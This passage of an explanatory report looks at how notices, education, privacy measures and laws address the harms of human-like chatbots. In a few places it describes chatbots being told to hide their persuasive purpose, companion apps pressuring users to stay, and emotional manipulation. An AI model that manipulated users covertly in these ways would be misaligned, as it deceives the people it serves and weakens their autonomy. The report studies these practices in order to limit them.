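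In every group, 98% or 99% of participants said afterwards that they had talked to an AI. The chatbot shifted the views of people who saw no notice by an average of 12.6 points on a 100-point scale. Even if a notice had fully protected the 1% or 2% who hadn't realised, it would have lowered that average by only about a quarter of a point. We can't infer from a short chat about policy how a reminder affects someone after six months with a companion. Notices are likely to have a similar problem there, though, because they can't correct users who already know they're talking to an AI.

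A more detailed notice might correct mistakes that users actually make. Tech Policy Press describes a North Carolina bill that would require companion chatbots to disclose that they are statistical models and feel no love or lust. Tech Policy Press also suggests that lawmakers consider limiting periodic reminders to emotional or intimate conversations. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo worry most about such conversations when the user is lonely, and would pause reminders when they could do harm. To settle this, researchers would have to vary both the wording and the timing of reminders, with safeguards for people in distress.

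### Teaching people how chatbots work

Education can improve people's understanding of a machine without making it seem less human. Freire and colleagues describe a study in which school students attended week-long programming workshops about Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa. Afterwards, the students thought Alexa was more intelligent and felt closer to it, and they did not find it significantly less human-like.

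The workshops may still have done some good. Students who learned what Alexa can do may have had good reason to rate it as more intelligent, and people often grow fond of things they have worked on. A better test of the lessons would be whether students could predict Alexa's mistakes more accurately.

Short explanations also look unpromising, since the videos that presented language models as machines or tools did not measurably change viewers' beliefs about the models' mental capacities. Practice seems to work better. Shaw and Nave's participants rejected more of a chatbot's wrong answers when they earned money for correct answers and got feedback on each problem, though the habit might not last once the payments stopped.

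### Keeping personal details out of reach

A chatbot could warn users before they send personal information. The disclosure experiments described earlier did not test such warnings, but they might appear too often to be effective. In the ChatGPT histories that Zaman and Garimella collected, more than a third of messages contained personal information, broadly defined. If a warning appeared for each of these messages, most people would soon stop reading the warnings.

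A filter that looked only for phone numbers, addresses and similar details would interrupt less often and could catch the contact details in a pasted CV. But it would not warn the woman whose questions about cocktails, brie and pillows together suggest that she is pregnant. Even a filter that looked for such hints might never warn her if it checked each message separately, because no single question makes pregnancy likely.

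Researchers have tested removing identifying details, but models could still identify most of the interviewees in Wen and Li's masked sample. Masking may protect other people better, because that sample included only people whom models had already identified. It also keeps names from casual readers.

If someone runs a model on their own computer and the text never leaves it, no company can store the text, read it or use it to choose advertisements. Confirming this takes no experiment, only a check that the software sends nothing out. Running a model locally doesn't protect conversations the user later publishes, and the user may have to accept a weaker model.

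Collecting less information also protects people, sometimes without reducing accuracy. The German survey personas were most accurate with only two answers beyond the core facts. That test didn't measure privacy, however, and an acquaintance might still recognise someone from the core facts.

ChatGPT's memory could follow the same principle. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* found that users had explicitly requested only 4% of 2,050 stored notes. If ChatGPT saved only what people asked it to, about 80 of those notes would remain. Users would lose some convenience, because few people think to mention in advance details such as being vegetarian. Letting users delete notes afterwards preserves that convenience, but the study's 80 participants would have had an average of about 26 notes each to check.

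### Limiting what a persuader can do

Rules against using sensitive traits are hard to enforce when harmless details reveal those traits. An advertising system that never records pregnancy could still learn that people who ask about brie and side-sleeping click on advertisements for prams. Auditors could test for this with pairs of simulated accounts that differ only in whether they ask those questions. Lurie and colleagues used simulated accounts in a similar way to look for differences by income and ethnicity.

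A ban on using personal data would also leave most political persuasion intact. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that it would reduce the effect of a persuasive conversation by only about 5%.

Telling people what a chatbot is trying to do seems much more effective. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr showed a third group the same label as the second, plus the chatbot's actual instructions. These included the position it would argue for, its method and an order to conceal its purpose.

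| What participants saw | Average change in support, in points |
|---|---|
| No notice | 12.6 |
| AI label | 13.1 |
| AI label and the chatbot's instructions | 6.3 |

Showing people the instructions reduced persuasion by 6.8 points, about 16 times as much as personal information increased it in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. The comparison is rough because Rauchfleisch and Jungherr chose issues on which chatbots had been especially persuasive. People who saw the instructions also argued back more, found the conversation more manipulative and supported stronger penalties for the campaign.

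We can't tell which part of the disclosure worked. All three groups heard that the chatbot came from a campaign promoting the policy, so knowing the sponsor was not enough to produce the effect. The order to conceal the chatbot's purpose may have put people off most. If so, a campaign could delete that order, comply with a disclosure law, and lose much less influence than the experiment suggests. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also warn that people may get used to such notices and that a campaign could misreport its aims, so they want the disclosures to be binding and open to audit.

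Carrella and colleagues found that warnings did not remove the advantage of targeted advertisements over untargeted ones. The two results are compatible, because a warning could weaken both kinds of advertisement and leave the gap between them. Neither experiment tested the labels on advertisements in ChatGPT. Those labels might add little, since Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite research in which disclosure had little effect when the intent to persuade was already obvious.

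Disclosing the aim to persuade would also reduce the influence of honest persuaders. For example, a health service that disclosed its aim of getting people vaccinated might lose some influence, just as people spreading vaccine scares might.

### Three tiers of control

Kirk and colleagues proposed a system of limits on personalised models in 2023, based on who may decide what.

| Tier | Who decides | Example |
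|---|---|---|
| One: fixed restrictions | The law, which the model's provider must implement | No threats of violence or terrorist content |
| Two: optional restrictions and requirements | The model's provider or the company that builds a product with it | Give several views on whether to legalise cannabis |
| Three: personal preferences | The user | Be sarcastic |

Nobody can use a lower tier to override a higher one. A user could ask for a rude chatbot, but not for one that explains how to build a bomb. An employer could also forbid rudeness, because staff might send the replies to customers and embarrass the company. The scheme gives users some freedom within limits, but it is a framework for making rules and has not been tested in practice.

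A serious objection to the tiered scheme is that it depends on the companies at the top. Kirk and colleagues assume that these companies will act in good faith or that regulators will make them, but acknowledge that anyone with enough skill and computing power can run an openly released model. A campaign that did so would be both the provider and the company building the product, so it could write the second tier to suit itself. The law would still apply, but the first tier covers content that is likely to be illegal, and a polite message tailored to a vegetarian's worries about farm animals is usually legal. Open models therefore let persuaders avoid a provider's limits, though they also let people keep their conversations on their own computers.

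Kirk and colleagues also do not settle which principles should determine what belongs in each tier. Their tiers classify a model's responses, so regulating how a company may collect and use a profile would require further rules.

### Laws against deception and dependence

The table shows how far the main laws address the three harms. The entries for China follow the draft rules of December 2025.

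| Law | Applies since | Unrealistic expectations | Loss of privacy | Targeted persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, ban on manipulation | 2 February 2025 | Only with significant harm | No | Only with significant harm |
| EU AI Act, duty to disclose AI | 2 August 2026 | Only the belief that it is human | No | No |
| New York companion law | 5 November 2025 | Partly | No | No |
| California companion law | 1 January 2026 | Partly | No | No |
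| China's rules on human-like services | 15 July 2026 | Yes | Partly | Emotional manipulation |
| EU data protection law (GDPR) | 25 May 2018 | No | Yes | Partly |
| EU political advertising regulation | 10 October 2025 | No | Partly | Political advertisements |

Article 5 of the EU AI Act prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The article also bans systems that distort behaviour by exploiting people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation, but only where significant harm is likely. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 but, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*,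 did not roll back anything already in force.

This rule would probably prohibit a companion chatbot from manipulating a lonely pensioner into handing over her savings, but not from making her feel guilty for saying goodnight, unless the lost sleep seriously harmed her. The rule would also be hard to apply to tailored political messages, because it is unclear when a changed vote counts as significant harm.

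Article 50 requires providers to make sure people know they are interacting with an AI system. It has applied since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems*. In the full guidelines, the Commission (2026) considers one prominent notice before the first interaction enough in most cases, but thinks AI companions are likely to need periodic reminders. A line in the terms and conditions is not enough, nor is calling the system an "assistant". Providers can omit the notice when the interaction is obviously with an AI, as with a coding tool for professional developers, but they must include it for a robotic pet that closely resembles a real animal.

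The duty may do little to help people avoid overreliance or calibrate their trust, although the Commission says it should. The people who adopted 80% of a chatbot's wrong answers in Shaw and Nave's experiments knew they were consulting an AI. A notice identifying a chatbot as an AI gives no information about how accurate it is, who can read the conversation or what it is designed to achieve.

New York's law requires a notice that the user is not communicating with a human. The notice is required at the start of an interaction, though it need not be given more than once a day, and again at least every three hours if the interaction continues. For a user who chats for two hours every evening, the law therefore requires only one notice a day. The law firm Morrison Foerster writes in *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws* that the notice must also describe the AI as unable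 to feel human emotions, but the statute, as reproduced in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025), does not require this.

Operators in New York must also take reasonable measures to detect and address expressions of suicidal thoughts, according to the law firm Davis Polk. This requirement makes users somewhat less mistaken if they assume that somebody would notice if they wrote about killing themselves. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day, but users cannot sue under the law, as Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect* explains.

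California requires operators of companion chatbots to notify users that the chatbot is not human if a reasonable person could mistake it for one. Operators must repeat the notice every three hours, but only for users they know are minors. They also need a protocol for users in crisis, and anyone injured by a violation can sue. In both states, a company could follow the companion law and still keep a user's confessions in a profile and use them to choose advertisements.

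China's rules on human-like interactive services took effect on 15 July 2026, according to *The dangerous illusion that AI understands, thinks and cares* (Lim, 2026). Besides notices, the draft that China's internet regulator published in December 2025 required companies to prompt users to take a break after two hours, let them leave easily and have a person take over when someone mentioned suicide. It also banned emotional manipulation and required separate consent before companies trained models on users' conversations. The draft covered services that imitate human personality and engage users emotionally, so it seems to exclude a businesslike chatbot, even one with a detailed user profile.

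### Laws on profiles and political advertising

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines profiling as the automated use of personal data to evaluate things about a person, such as their health, interests or behaviour. People can demand a copy of their data, and if they object to profiling for direct marketing, the company must stop. They also have a right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to purely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, though an advertisement for a meal kit would rarely count as one.

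The GDPR gives extra protection to data about health, religion, sexual orientation, political opinions and similar matters. Companies need explicit consent or another specific justification to use such data. In a 2022 case from Lithuania, the EU's Court of Justice held that this protection also covers data that reveal these facts indirectly. A company that inferred from a woman's questions about brie and pillows that she was pregnant could therefore not defend itself by saying she never mentioned it, though she would have to find out about the inference before she could challenge it.

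Kirk and colleagues doubt that users could enforce their right to erasure against a language model. A company can easily delete a note that its software copies into the prompt, but it may not be able to find and remove what the model learned from one user's messages during training.

The GDPR does not apply to anonymous data, so it may not cover personas derived from surveys. Whether data are anonymous depends on the means that somebody is reasonably likely to use for identification, including their cost and the time they take. As searches like those by Lermen and colleagues become cheaper, an unchanged collection that counted as anonymous when its creators published it may stop qualifying.

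The EU's political advertising regulation deals with persuasion more directly. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr explain that advertisers must label political advertisements and name the sponsor. If they use personal data for targeting, they must also explain the main criteria and the logic behind them. Online, they may target people only with data collected from them, and only with their explicit and separate consent. They may not profile people using the sensitive categories at all. Google and Meta responded by ending political advertising in the EU.

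The regulation would make it difficult for online political advertisements to use what a voter has confided to a chatbot. But according to Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, it does not cover AI chatbots, although in experiments conversations have persuaded people more than single messages. Its targeting rules also do not apply to a campaign that tests drafts on simulated voters and sends everyone the best-performing draft. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr would extend the regulation's logic to persuasive chatbots, which would have to disclose their aims and instructions.

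### Should chatbots be less human-like?

Some critics would reduce these risks by making chatbots less like people. In *Chatbots Are Not People*, a report for the consumer group Public Citizen, Claypool (2023) calls the dangers of human-like systems "designed-in". Lim considers deception the main ethical concern and wants people to stop calling AI systems "teammates" and their errors "hallucinations". If companies choose to make chatbots human-like and benefit from it, asking them to justify that choice seems reasonable.

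Díaz, Shelby and colleagues (2025) take a more permissive view in *How Tech Workers Contend with Hazards of Humanlikeness in Generative AI*. They describe anthropomorphism as a hazard, meaning a condition that can lead to harm, rather than as a harm in itself. They also say it has benefits, such as helping people interact in socially appropriate ways. All four authors work at Google, which sells human-like chatbots, but the distinction is sound because designers can warn people about a hazard or reduce it without banning its source.

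Accessibility is a good reason to keep some human-like features. Kirk and colleagues expect personalised models to help people with visual impairments, particularly when combined with speech recognition. A blind user may need a chatbot to speak, and the voice that Cohn and colleagues tested raised human-likeness scores by less than one point out of 25. Freire and colleagues suggest voices that don't perfectly reproduce human speech, which could preserve most of the benefit. They would avoid human-like cues that a system doesn't need for its purpose.

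That principle works well for a tax assistant but poorly for a companion, whose purpose is to be warm. It would allow the most human-like design in the products where users are most likely to become attached. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel proposes instead that AI systems should provoke emotions appropriate to their moral standing, so that nobody grieves for a mere tool. Freire and colleagues point out that designers would first have to know a system's moral standing.

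Only modest evidence supports the view that companions provide comfort. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that an experiment with more than 12,000 French adults found that talking to a chatbot may leave people lonelier. Guingrich and Graziano's trial found no overall effect, though *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) adds that the control group's word games were more habit-forming than the companion. The trial did not include a less human-like companion, so it can't show that users would be better off with one.

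The argument that adults should be free to use companion chatbots doesn't depend on lasting benefits. Adults spend money and time on many things that don't make them less lonely, and someone who knows what a companion chatbot is may simply enjoy it. Critics can reply that the choice is less free when the company profits from every extra hour of use and can change the companion's character overnight. A law could address both practices without making chatbots less warm.

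For example, a law could prohibit messages that pressure users to stay after they say goodbye. In the audit by De Freitas and colleagues, Flourish sent no such messages, so a companion app can evidently work without them. The app could still have a voice and a name and express sympathy. This rule would not satisfy people who consider the sympathy itself a deception, but it remains an open question whether it deceives users who know it is simulated.
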